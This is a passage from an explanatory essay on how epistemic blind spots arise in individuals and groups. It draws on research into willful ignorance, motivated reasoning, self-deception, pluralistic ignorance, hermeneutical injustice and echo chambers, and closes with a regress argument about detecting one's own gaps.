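Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals*, also found that overconfident people had lower opinions of the outside factor, but found no evidence that the way they learned caused this.

In *Learning with Misspecified Models*, Galindo (2023) compared several theories and found that one in which people hold a fixed view of their own ability fit only a minority of participants. Most fit a theory in which people credit good results to ability and blame bad ones on circumstances. This finding supports the second reply of Heidhues and colleagues better than their original assumption, because in that theory overconfidence results from biased learning.

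### When the truth is one of the options

The manager might also compare her beliefs with a rival theory. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent who keeps using one model until a rival fits the data better by a set factor, such as five. The rival may even be the correct model.

Suppose the manager has already settled on freedom of −5 when someone suggests, correctly, that she and her team are both of quality 0. At that level of freedom, this theory predicts the same output as her own theory, −4, so each new week supports both equally and she never has a reason to switch. Other rivals can fit better only by chance. By a standard result in probability, the chance that a given rival will ever fit five times better than her own theory is at most one in five. If she considers many rivals at once, it is more likely that one of them will. Ba shows that even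 the correct model may then fail to last, unless the agent is very reluctant to switch.

Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival only if it leads the agent to actions whose results it predicts perfectly. Even then, it is guaranteed some chance of surviving each challenge only if the agent's initial beliefs are close to the ones that support those actions. The manager in the example started out with an accurate view of her team. Given her false view of herself, no single opinion of the team fits the results of all her early choices. The true theory does, so she would probably switch to it if she compared the two over her whole record. Her mistake would be more likely to last if the team's previous manager had already convinced her that the team was bad.

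Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to survive this kind of competition than underconfidence, because it leads to self-reinforcing beliefs about the world. This could help explain why overconfidence is so common, even if people get no pleasure from thinking well of themselves.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of Ba's paper, adds that a simple wrong model can last longer than a complex correct one, even with unlimited data. A complex model has to spread probability over many possibilities, most of which fit the data badly, while a simple one can concentrate it on a single possibility that happens to fit.

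A general worry that her model leaves something out might not help the manager for long. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent who hedges against this worry, but who worries less when her model explains past results well. Once the manager's opinion of her team had settled at −5, her model would correctly predict each week's average output, so her worry would tend to fade while she kept losing 4 a week.

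## When an agent is rewarded for not knowing

People sometimes gain from not knowing something, unlike the manager, who gains nothing from misjudging her team. Ignorance can spare them guilt, worry or an expensive duty. That reward can keep a gap in their world-model open, and it may also teach them to stop noticing the gap.

### The hidden-consequences experiment

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave people an easy way to stay ignorant. One player, the chooser, picked option A or option B, and the choice also set the pay of an anonymous second player. The pair was equally likely to be in either of two games:

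| Game | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | Chooser gets $6, other player $1 | Both get $5 |
| Interests agree | Chooser gets $6, other player $5 | Chooser gets $5, other player $1 |

When choosers knew they were in the first game, 74% gave up a dollar so that the other player would get $5. In another version, the screen hid the other player's pay unless the chooser clicked a button to reveal it. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without clicking. In the game where interests conflicted, only 37% now chose the fair option. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

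Some choosers might only have wanted to avoid the extra click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore had choosers open one of two folders, marked "reveal" and "do not reveal", so that looking took no more effort than not looking. Of those offered the folders, 53% chose not to look. When interests conflicted, 78% of choosers who knew the payoffs chose fairly, compared with 22% of those who could avoid knowing them. Only 27 people made choices in this experiment, but later research covers many more people.

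In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that about 40% of people avoided information about the consequences of their choices when they could. Two of the researchers wrote in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that 55% of people chose the fair option when they knew the consequences, compared with 39% when they could avoid knowing. The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Grossman and Hua found avoidance rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies and note that there was no effect in experiments in Norway.

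### Do avoiders want to stay ignorant?

A chooser who takes the $6 without looking may not be avoiding the information in order to be selfish. As far as the chooser knows, the other player would get $3 on average from either option, so choosing B would cost the chooser a dollar and, on average, not help the other player. Even a generous person who hadn't noticed the button would have reason to choose A. For this reason, Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, think Vu's team was too quick to conclude that selfishness is the main cause.

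Vu's team has better evidence from comparing people who chose to look at the other player's payoff with people who were told it. If avoiders had missed the button at random, the two groups should have been equally generous, but those who looked were seven percentage points more likely to choose the fair option. That counts against pure confusion, but indifference could still explain the gap, because people who don't care what the other player gets have no reason to look, and their absence makes the group that does look more generous.

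The same figures suggest that many avoiders were not indifferent. If 60% of people look and 62% of those are fair, nearly 45% of the avoiders would have to be fair when told for the overall figure to be 55%. This calculation assumes that choosing to look doesn't itself make people more generous.

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the motive more directly in six studies with 6,421 people. In their main control condition, the chooser's pay went to a third person, so choosers could no longer profit from being unfair and had no use for an excuse. Avoidance fell only from 62–73% to 41–56%, depending on the study, when it should have almost disappeared if excuses were the main reason for it. By this measure, the wish to protect one's image accounted for 14% to 34% of avoidance.

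In another control condition, the chooser received both players' pay, at a tenth of the usual stakes. Someone who didn't look could earn 90 cents on average by choosing A, while someone who looked could earn $1.05. There was no other player to treat unfairly, but 55% still didn't look.

Avoidance in the original game fell from 65% to 21% when Exley and Kessler made people say whether they wanted the information before choosing an option. Ignorance may be a poor excuse once a person has openly declined the information, or the question may prompt people who hadn't thought about looking. The second explanation seems to account for much of the drop, because avoidance also fell from 45% to 20% in a version where the choosers had no money at stake. Grossman and Hua give more weight to the first, citing experiments in which people readily looked when staying ignorant would not have excused a selfish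 choice.

tho Pesch and colleagues had 878 people make several kinds of choice over ten days, which let them compare each person's behaviour across situations. In one, people divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities and had to weigh fairness against the total amount given. In the last, one option was plainly better for the charities. About 23% avoided the information when their own money was at stake. These avoiders divided as follows:

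| When they avoided the information | Likely reason | Share of avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| Only when their own money was at stake | An excuse, or indifference to the charity | 41% |
| Also when they had to weigh one charity against another | Dislike of difficult choices | 19% |
| In all three situations | Inattention | 33% |

Only about half of the first group were generous when they knew the consequences and selfish when they could avoid knowing. That half made up 21% of all the avoiders. The share protecting their image may be higher, because someone who would be selfish anyway might still avoid the information to feel better about it. The reasons are also inferences from what people did, and some people fitted none of these patterns. But together with Exley and Kessler's results, these findings suggest that some people do avoid information to have an excuse, and that this explains only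 a minority of avoidance in this game.

### Investors who look away

Investors can avoid unpleasant information without harming anyone else. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, proposed that paying close attention to news makes good news feel better and bad news feel worse. They predicted that investors would therefore check their portfolios more often when they expected good news. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Attention*, found this pattern in daily records of investors' account logins. Logins fell by 9.5% after the market declined, and investors paid less attention when an index of expected market swings was high.

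According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, the effect was also stronger among people with larger balances. Laziness doesn't easily explain this, since they had more reason to look. But these are records of ordinary behaviour, not an experiment, and some investors may log in after a rise because they want to sell. Looking away may also be sensible. Columbia Business School notes that it may keep investors from overreacting to a fall.

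### From avoidance to a blind spot

A chooser who decides not to click does not have an epistemic blind spot at that moment, because she knows that the other player will get either $1 or $5 and can see the button that would tell her which. Haas and Vogt call this registered ignorance. Similarly, an investor who doesn't check his account after a crash usually knows that the market has fallen and that he could look up his losses.

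Repeated avoidance could remove an agent's knowledge of what it is avoiding. Suppose a man falls behind with his taxes and leaves a letter from the tax office unopened. At first he knows exactly what he is avoiding. Then he puts the letter in a drawer, where it no longer reminds him. After a few weeks, he starts to assume that he owes very little, since people tend to fill a gap in their knowledge with the answer they like most. When he plans a holiday, he forgets the tax and leaves it out of his budget. This blind spot will last until something reminds him.

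Memory could speed up this process. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews research in which people protect a flattering view of themselves by remembering selectively and avoiding information. Someone who avoids a fact may therefore also forget having avoided it.

The experiments on hidden consequences don't show whether avoidance develops in this way, because most of them record a single decision. Participants in the ten-day study by tho Pesch and colleagues became less likely to avoid the information over time. But the researchers presented the choice again each time, whereas the man with the letter can arrange never to see it.

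### Thoughts that become rarer

In 2010, a post on the forum LessWrong popularised the term *ugh field* for a subject that a person has learned to avoid thinking about. Suppose a man owes taxes. Each time he remembers them, he feels bad, and he feels better as soon as he thinks of something else. The relief rewards him for avoiding the subject. Eventually he turns his attention elsewhere at the sight of an official envelope, before he has consciously thought about the debt.

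Suppose a man who owes tax thinks about it on half of all days, and each time, the discomfort makes him a fifth less likely to think about it on later days. After ten such occasions, he will think about it on only about one day in 19 (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.054). He never decided to forget the debt, and he still owes the money. As in the hot stove effect, he never finds out whether the problem is easier to solve than he fears.

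The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander offered a more general explanation in a 2022 essay, *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning means doing more of whatever turns out better than expected and less of whatever turns out worse. It works well for actions. Someone who gets mauled in lion country should become less inclined to go there.

The same rule would be disastrous for eyesight. Recognising a lion is frightening, so people whose vision learned from reward would gradually stop recognising lions, and one would eventually kill them. Alexander infers that the brain must largely keep this kind of learning out of perception. Thinking is harder to classify. A person can choose to think about a tax bill, just as he can choose to visit lion country, but thinking about the bill is also how he finds out what he owes. If the brain treats this thinking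 as an action, the unpleasant result will teach him to do it less, even though the bad news was true and useful.

He feels relief within a second of changing the subject. The fine comes months later, when it is hard to connect with any particular moment of avoidance, so it is unlikely to teach him the opposite lesson.

Worry is a problem for this account. Many people can't stop thinking about a debt or an illness, even though the thought is painful every time. If discomfort always made thoughts rarer, they would worry less and less. Perhaps worrying brings a reward of its own, such as the feeling of doing something about the problem, but we would then have to explain why some painful subjects lead to worry and others to avoidance.

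The idea of an ugh field and Alexander's explanation rest mainly on introspection and an analogy with other kinds of learning. The experiments with hidden payoffs and the records of investors' logins show people failing to seek outside information, but they don't show that painful thoughts become rarer.

### Reality-masking puzzles

A reward can also change the evidence that reaches a person. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), Anna Salamon gives an example from her work as a maths tutor. After some months, she realised she had been unconsciously learning to get her students to act as if her explanations made sense, even when they didn't.

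This could happen without anyone intending it. A tutor explains something and looks for a reaction. She enjoys nods and dislikes confused faces, so she drifts towards whatever produces nods, such as a hopeful "Does that make sense?" The students learn that nodding pleases her and ends the questions. She then sees more nods and takes them as evidence that she teaches well. Salamon writes that "a small optimizer inside of me" was learning to hide parts of the world from her.

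The tutor has a blind spot in the full sense. She needs to know what her students don't understand, but her model of the lesson contains only students who seem to follow. Unlike the chooser who doesn't click, she never turned down information. She kept watching her students closely, but her own behaviour had made their reactions less informative.

Salamon calls such a situation a *reality-masking puzzle*. A *reality-revealing puzzle* leaves a person better able to see the world, as when a child whittles a stick and learns how wood behaves. One activity can involve both, since the child may also be learning not to notice when a carving turns out worse than he hoped.

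Salamon sees the same danger at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation she helped to found that teaches reasoning. People came to its workshops with habits, such as dismissing whatever sounded absurd, that protected them from wild claims. These habits also made it harder to think about the risks of artificial intelligence, so an instructor trying to help with that could weaken them, and participants might then find it harder to spot false claims about other things. Salamon guesses that the organisation's methods had hidden a significant but not overwhelming amount in such ways.

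When several readers asked what made a puzzle reality-masking, Salamon explained in the comments that a "puzzle" is anything that gets a particular person to try things out and learn from the results. Whether it masks reality depends on which process is learning to control which. The child sees more of the world as he learns to control the knife, but a person often sees less when some process outside their central self learns to control what that self sees. Salamon wanted to extend the difference between reasoning and rationalising to cases like the tutor's, where the learning takes place in several people at once.

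She was not satisfied with these terms and asked readers to help improve them. One case that troubled her was a person whose gut feeling that a strange argument will go wrong stops him from following it. If he trains himself to ignore the feeling, his explicit reasoning gains access to the world, but his gut feeling loses its influence. Whether the training reveals or masks reality then depends on which of the two counts as his central self.

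Readers also objected that the masking might come from the person rather than the puzzle. Ben Pace had tutored children in maths without the same effect. He wasn't paid, had taken it on because his mother told him to, and cared little about results, so he mostly drew diagrams and had fun. Another reader, Chris Leong, thought masking probably came from an interaction between the person and the puzzle. Salamon agreed that puzzles differ from person to person, and she liked Pace's example.

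Pace's experience suggests that rewards matter more than the subject or the tutor's character. A third reader made a similar point about proxy measures of success. A tutor who judges herself by how rarely her students look confused can improve her score by talking more and answering her own questions before they have time to think. This is a plausible account of how such blind spots form, but the evidence is a few people's memories of their own teaching, and nobody measured what the students had understood.

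### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In 2011, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar may give himself away through nervousness or the effort of keeping the truth and the lie apart. Someone who believes his own false story has neither problem. If others later discover the story is false, they may also punish him less, because he seems to have made an honest mistake.

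Some experiments support parts of this argument. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested 688 people in two experiments, published in 2019. After a difficult mental task, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. These participants then privately rated their own performance more highly than the other half did. The researchers also used partly random feedback to raise some people's confidence, and the more confident people were more persuasive. There is also evidence for the reduced punishment. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber in which ignorance protected people from some of the blame for a selfish choice.

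Critics doubt that ordinary liars run much risk of being caught. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people told truths from lies correctly only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If lies are so hard to detect, liars gain little extra by believing their own. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory studies make detection harder than it was for our ancestors, who mostly had to deceive people who knew them well, because the judges in these studies usually don't know the speaker and can't ask questions.

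Even if confidence helps people persuade others today, it might have evolved for a different reason, such as encouraging them to attempt difficult things. Self-deception also has a drawback that the experiments barely measure, because a person who believes his own story will act on it even when nobody is watching.

Critics have also objected that von Hippel and Trivers use "self-deception" too broadly, because they count a one-sided search for information as self-deception even if the person never learns the truth. No part of the person then knows the truth and hides it from the rest, so "bias" may be a better word. Overconfidence alone does not show self-deception in the stricter sense, which would require evidence that some part of the person still knows the truth.

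## What a group makes hard to say or think

Hiding an opinion from other people limits what they can know, unlike hiding a tax letter from oneself. When people who hold a view stop expressing it, others lose the evidence that anyone holds it, and in time the view may stop occurring to anyone.

### How hidden views mislead other people

Social pressure can lead people to publicly express views they don't privately hold, which the economist Timur Kuran named *preference falsification*. Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification* quotes his definition of a private preference as the one a person would express without that pressure.

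Silence is a milder response to the same pressure, and it can mislead people just as badly. Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses, and 80 of them privately think its new twelve-hour shifts are dangerous. The managers are proud of the shifts, so only one critic in ten speaks up, while half of the 20 supporters praise the shifts. A new manager hears from eight critics and ten supporters, all of them honest. If she assumes that they are typical, she will conclude that only about 44% of the nurses think the shifts are dangerous.

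The nurses hear the same 18 opinions, so a critic may conclude that most of her colleagues disagree with her, which gives her another reason to keep quiet. The hospital then has *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. It could continue even if the managers stopped caring what anyone said.

Kuran used this idea to explain why revolutions, such as those in Eastern Europe in 1989, surprise even the people who take part. Suppose ten colleagues all privately want their boss to resign. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will say so once two others have, and the remaining seven are waiting for three, four, five and so on up to nine. Only one person speaks, and the boss looks safe. Then one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. He speaks, which is enough for the next person, and soon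 all ten have spoken. Someone who knew all ten private opinions could still have failed to predict this.

### What Saudi men thought of one another

In Saudi Arabia, a husband often has the final say over whether his wife takes a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether husbands misjudged what other men would think. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29.

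In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a 20-dollar gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their own group. Finally, every man chose between a 5-dollar gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. Chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. The increase came from men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to 34%. The figure made no clear difference to the other men, but there were too few of them to establish that they responded differently from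 those who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men and reached enough of them to compare 381:

| What the husbands reported | Had not seen the figure | Had seen the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
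| Average estimate of neighbours' support for women working | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance. The other differences are clearer, but they are based on what husbands said, and a man who has learned that his neighbours approve of working women may be more willing to say that his wife is looking for work.

Another experiment avoided that problem by recording what women did. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It first told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up there from 15% to 26%.

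The men might have overstated their support to please the researchers. In the national survey, which covered about 1,500 men, Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by having some men report only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. Some lists included the statement about women working and others didn't, so the difference between the average counts gives the share of men who agreed with it. That share was 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed openly.

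In a further survey, many Saudi men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged other men's opinions far more than those who discussed it often. This fits the idea that hidden opinions cause the error, although men could avoid a subject for reasons other than fear. In the Riyadh experiment, men whose guesses were less accurate also tended to be less confident, so some had at least a faint sense that they might be wrong.

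### How common such mistakes are

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely reproduced the underestimation among male and female students at a university in Riyadh, but found a markedly different pattern for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. People misjudge each other on many other subjects too. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers that measured 434 beliefs about other people. When it compared beliefs with the truth, most people were roughly right in only about a fifth of cases. The reviewers did not choose papers for having found mistakes, so their search method alone does not explain the high rate of error.

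People also misjudge matters that nobody is hiding, such as how many immigrants live in a country, so a mistake about other people's opinions doesn't prove that anyone has concealed them. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) analysed a survey of 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, most people supported women's freedom to work outside the home, and people underestimated that support. But people also overestimated support for unpopular views. Canadians thought that almost 70% of women wanted employers to give women priority for leadership jobs, when only a minority did. These errors appear to arise mainly because people tend to overestimate whichever view is rarer and to exaggerate the difference between men's and women's opinions.

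The first tendency could explain much of the Saudi result even if nobody concealed their views. Someone who is unsure and guesses halfway between the truth and 50% will put 87% support at about 69%. The men's average guess was 63%. But *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of Americans support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, while the average American puts support at 37%. Uncertainty alone can't explain that result, because it would not pull the average guess below 50%.

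Beliefs about others can also be out of date. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that pluralistic ignorance can arise when private attitudes change faster than beliefs about them, even if everyone is open about their views. For example, if support for a reform rises by 10 points a year, from 40% to 90%, and each year people close a third of the gap between their estimate and the truth, after five years they will put support at about 73%. A short delay like this does not fit Saudi Arabia, where a 2010–2011 survey had already found 77% of men in favour. The model does allow for longer delays in societies with strict norms, because behaviour there is a poor guide to what people think.

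Correcting the mistake does not always have as large an effect as it did in Riyadh. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) tested a similar correction with 3,653 adults in 11 countries. Telling people how many others accept that humans cause climate change had almost no effect, though it may have slightly increased their willingness to voice that opinion. Bursztyn and Yang found that corrections usually change beliefs about others, but that large changes in behaviour appear mostly in studies that measure behaviour right after the correction. The Saudi husbands could act on the information unusually directly, because many already supported women working but feared what the neighbours would think.

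### From the unthinkable to the unthought

In the examples so far, people have known their own opinions. Kuran (1993) argues in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* that hiding an opinion can eventually make it disappear. When people misrepresent their beliefs, public discussion gets poorer. People learn much of what they know from that discussion, so their private knowledge gets poorer too, and a belief they treat as unthinkable tends to stop occurring to them.

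Kuran describes two ways this happens. Within a generation, people rely on *social proof*, treating the fact that others believe something as a reason to believe it. Between generations, people tend not to think about questions their elders treated as settled. He also distinguishes *hard beliefs*, which rest on a person's own observation and reasoning, from *soft beliefs*, which rest only on social proof.

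A nurse at the hospital who has made a mistake in the eleventh hour of a shift has a hard belief that long shifts are dangerous. A recruit who has only heard that they are safe has a soft belief that they are. While the older nurses work there, their view survives in private. Once they retire, a recruit who makes the same mistake may blame her own carelessness and may never consider the length of the shift. If so, she is unaware of the possibility in the economists' sense, and she has an epistemic blind spot that none of the original critics had.

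The evidence is strongest that people misjudge what others think. Researchers have repeatedly compared people's views with what others believe those views are, and have found large gaps. There is also good evidence that people conceal views under pressure. Gavrilets and colleagues cite Republicans in the United States who support childhood vaccines but take less part in online discussions when a vocal minority of their party opposes the vaccines. It is still a conjecture that concealment makes people stop thinking of an idea. This is hard to test, because survey designers can ask only about ideas they have thought of, and asking about an idea brings it to mind.

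The history of Eastern Europe also counts against it. Opposition to communist rule there survived four decades of pressure and reappeared within weeks, perhaps because people kept forming hard beliefs from their own experience of shortages and police informers. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) offers limited support for Kuran's point about generations. People who rarely discuss a subject have fewer occasions to change their minds about it, so opinion changes mostly as younger people replace older ones. But a younger generation can hold a different opinion without having forgotten the old one.

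### The parable of lightning

A society might hope to limit the damage by protecting only falsehoods that don't matter. Scott Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex's *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017) that this would fail. He imagines that every government, church and university decides to insist that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing practical depends on the claim, but Alexander expects the harm to spread:

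1. The authorities can't admit that the claim is a pretence, so they have to present it as a scientific discovery.
2. Some honest people believe them and politely try to correct the error. The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich did something similar when he wrote to Stalin's government to explain how it could run the economy better.
3. Curious people are the most likely to notice the error, because they watch storms closely, read old books or work out how fast light travels through rain.
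4. Punishment therefore falls mainly on curious people, and then on the teachers and schools that made them curious.
5. Other opinions that such people tend to hold lose respect, because their supporters include so many lightning heretics.

Physics also suffers directly, since the speed of light now has to follow one rule in thunderstorms and another everywhere else.

Even mild punishment could have a large effect over time. Suppose half of a country's science teachers are unusually curious, and that each year one in ten of them loses their job over lightning, compared with one in a hundred of the others. After 20 years, only about 13% of the original teachers who remain will be unusually curious.

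The argument depends on how closely the protected claim connects to other things people study. The order of thunder and lightning follows from the speeds of light and sound, so anyone who studies either can run into the contradiction. Few curious people would discover a false claim about how many buttons a dead king had on his coat, because it connects to little else. A reader of Slate Star Codex objected that the thunder and lightning example is unrealistic, because real orthodoxies are harder to check and usually serve somebody's purposes. The difficulty of checking them weakens the argument, since fewer people will discover the error. Their usefulness arguably strengthens it, because authorities will defend a useful falsehood harder.

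Another reader suggested Soviet biology as a real case. From the 1930s, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, rejected the genetics that began with Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. The plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who opposed him, died in prison in 1943. A Soviet biologist repeated Mendel's experiment and thought the results contradicted Mendel's laws. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov showed that the results fit those laws after allowing for chance. Lysenko replied that mathematics had no authority in biology. To protect a false belief about heredity, he had to reject the use of statistics in biology, which is the kind of spread that Alexander predicts.

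Soviet mathematics flourished, however. Kolmogorov said what the authorities wanted to hear about politics, did outstanding work and used his standing to protect other scientists. His career suggests that damage can stay within the fields closest to a protected falsehood if people can learn which subjects to avoid. Alexander accepts this up to a point, and recommends that those who know the truth warn others privately. But he thinks the warnings will always miss some people, because anyone who gives one risks being exposed, though his argument is a parable and can't show how many people would be missed.

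### Experiences without a name

Kuran's unthought ideas were once available and then disappeared. Other ideas are missing because the people who need them have had little say in the concepts that their society shares. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes what this can do to someone trying to make sense of their own life. A *hermeneutical gap* is a missing shared concept that leaves people unable to understand or explain part of their experience. ("Hermeneutical" means having to do with interpretation.)

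Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s. A professor repeatedly touched her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. The stress made her ill, and when the university would not transfer her, she resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to explain why she had left. She did not know how to describe what had happened, so she gave personal reasons, and the office rejected her claim. In 1975, Wood met with other women at Cornell, and they found that nearly all of them had similar stories. While planning a public meeting, they looked for a name that would cover everything from persistent remarks to assault, and chose "sexual harassment".

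Before that, people might have called the professor's behaviour flirting, and called Wood humourless for minding it. Fricker points out that the professor may not have understood what he was doing either, but that the missing concept harmed only Wood. She attributes the gap to how few women worked in law, journalism, politics and universities, where people develop and spread shared concepts. She contrasts this with bad luck, such as having a disease that medicine does not yet understand.

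Several philosophers think Fricker is wrong about where the gap in understanding lies. Rebecca Mason argued in 2011 that people without power often understand their experiences well among themselves, even when the wider society does not. In 2012, Gaile Pohlhaus called the refusal of people in powerful positions to use concepts that others have already developed *willful hermeneutical ignorance*, and Kristie Dotson made a related argument. In their view, people who experience an injustice may have the words for it and still not be understood by others.

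Early American court cases support this objection. Paulette Barnes said her boss at the Environmental Protection Agency had abolished her job because she refused to have an affair with him. A judge dismissed her discrimination claim in 1974, before the women at Cornell chose their term, and described the dispute as an "inharmonious personal relationship". Barnes had explained clearly enough what had happened and why it was wrong. An appeals court ruled in her favour in 1977.

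A defender of Fricker could reply that the judge's response is what we would expect when a shared concept is missing. Barnes could describe the events, but she could not point to a familiar category that would have made the wrong obvious to him. Fricker has since accepted that a group may have a concept that others lack, and she counts this as another form of hermeneutical injustice. The two sides still differ over the remedy. People need the chance to compare experiences, as the women at Cornell did, if nobody has the concept, but if some people already have it, the others need to listen.

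The cases also differ in who has the blind spot. Wood knew that something was badly wrong and could roughly say where, so her state was closer to registered ignorance than to a blind spot. The clearest blind spot belonged to institutions such as the benefits office, which needed to know why women were leaving their jobs and could record the answer as "personal reasons".

### White ignorance

The philosopher Charles Mills thought that an entire society could be organised so that its dominant group fails to understand it. His essay "White Ignorance" (2007) uses the term for false belief, or a lack of true belief, in which white racism or white domination plays a crucial causal role. This excludes ignorance that has nothing to do with race, such as a white person not knowing the boiling point of lead. But a white person who thinks that slavery has no effect on who owns property today may have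 white ignorance, if race helps explain why he thinks so. He may have no dislike of Black people and have simply trusted his teachers. Black people can have white ignorance too if they learn from the same sources.

Mills traces this ignorance to several of the sources from which people build their world-models. Concepts can contribute to it, as when people learn that Europeans "discovered" a continent where millions already lived. A society's memory can too. Mills mentions the records of the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium had burned before he gave up the colony in 1908. Forced labour under his rule had led to millions of deaths. Limits on testimony can have the same effect. Before the American Civil War, many states barred Black people from testifying against white people, so courts could not hear from some of the best-informed witnesses. The dominant group's interests also matter,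 because people who benefit from an arrangement have a reason not to examine it.

The causal part of Mills's claim is hard to establish, since most people know little history and are bad at estimating statistics. The psychologists Michael Kraus, Julian Rucker and Jennifer Richeson (2017) asked Black and white Americans to estimate how close the two groups were to economic equality. On average, participants overestimated current equality by about 25%. Both groups made the mistake, which is consistent with Mills's view that it can spread to everyone, but also with a general weakness at estimation. White participants became more accurate after the researchers drew their attention to discrimination. This suggests that some of them had relevant knowledge they were not using, which is harder to explain as an inability to estimate. It does not show that white domination caused them to leave that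 knowledge out.

### Missing voices and discredited voices

Mills's courtroom example combines two ways a group can lose evidence. It can fail to hear certain people, or hear them and refuse to believe them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates these in "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles" (2020). An *epistemic bubble* leaves out relevant voices, often by accident, as when someone gets all her news from friends who share her politics. An *echo chamber* teaches its members to distrust outsiders.

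Hearing the missing arguments can be enough to burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may make matters worse. Suppose a radio host warns his listeners that corrupt journalists will attack him. One listener thinks journalists are equally likely to be corrupt or honest. She expects corrupt journalists to attack the host for certain, and honest ones to do so half the time. When the attacks come, Bayes' rule raises her credence that journalists are corrupt from 50% to 67%. She has reasoned correctly from what the host told her, but she is now less likely to believe the next criticism. She knows what the critics claim, but her world-model gives their claims little weight as evidence.

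Social bubbles alone do not easily explain why Americans underestimate support for climate policy, because bubbles tend to raise the average estimate of support for a popular policy. Suppose two-thirds of people support a policy, and everyone is twice as likely to know a given person if that person agrees with them. Supporters will then make up four-fifths of a supporter's acquaintances and half of an opponent's, so supporters will overestimate support and opponents will underestimate it. The average estimate will be 70%, slightly too high. Landgren and colleagues show that bubbles alone could produce the real pattern only if opponents mixed mostly with each other while supporters also mixed mostly with opponents. The model fits more easily if news media also give critics too much space, but the evidence that American media do this is mixed.

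Researchers disagree about how common bubbles and echo chambers are, partly because they measure different things. A 2022 review for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that only about 6% to 8% of people in the UK get their online news almost entirely from one political side. Social media look more divided. In a study of Facebook during the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that about half of what a typical user saw came from sources that shared the user's politics. When they cut that content by about a third for more than 23,000 users over three months, the users' political attitudes did not measurably change.

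Nguyen replies that such findings concern bubbles. People who follow news from both sides may still be in an echo chamber if they trust only one side. In a 2018 experiment whose results are consistent with this, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that repeated messages from the opposing political side. Republicans who did so became more conservative, while Democrats showed no significant change. Bail's team did not establish that distrust caused the shift, and counting which sources people see cannot establish it either. To find out how many people live in echo chambers, researchers would have to measure whom people trust and where that trust came from.

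## How blind spots can be detected

Someone in an echo chamber may check what she hears and still be misled, because she checks it against the sources she has learned to trust. A general version of this problem seems to show that no agent can ever find its own blind spots:

1. To check its model, an agent has to use a model, which determines where it looks and what it expects to see.
2. Any gap in the agent's model is also a gap in its checks.
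3. A check cannot find a gap that it shares.
4. Therefore, no agent can find its own gaps.

Checking the checks would not help, because each further check would require another model with the same gap, without end. The argument is therefore called a regress.

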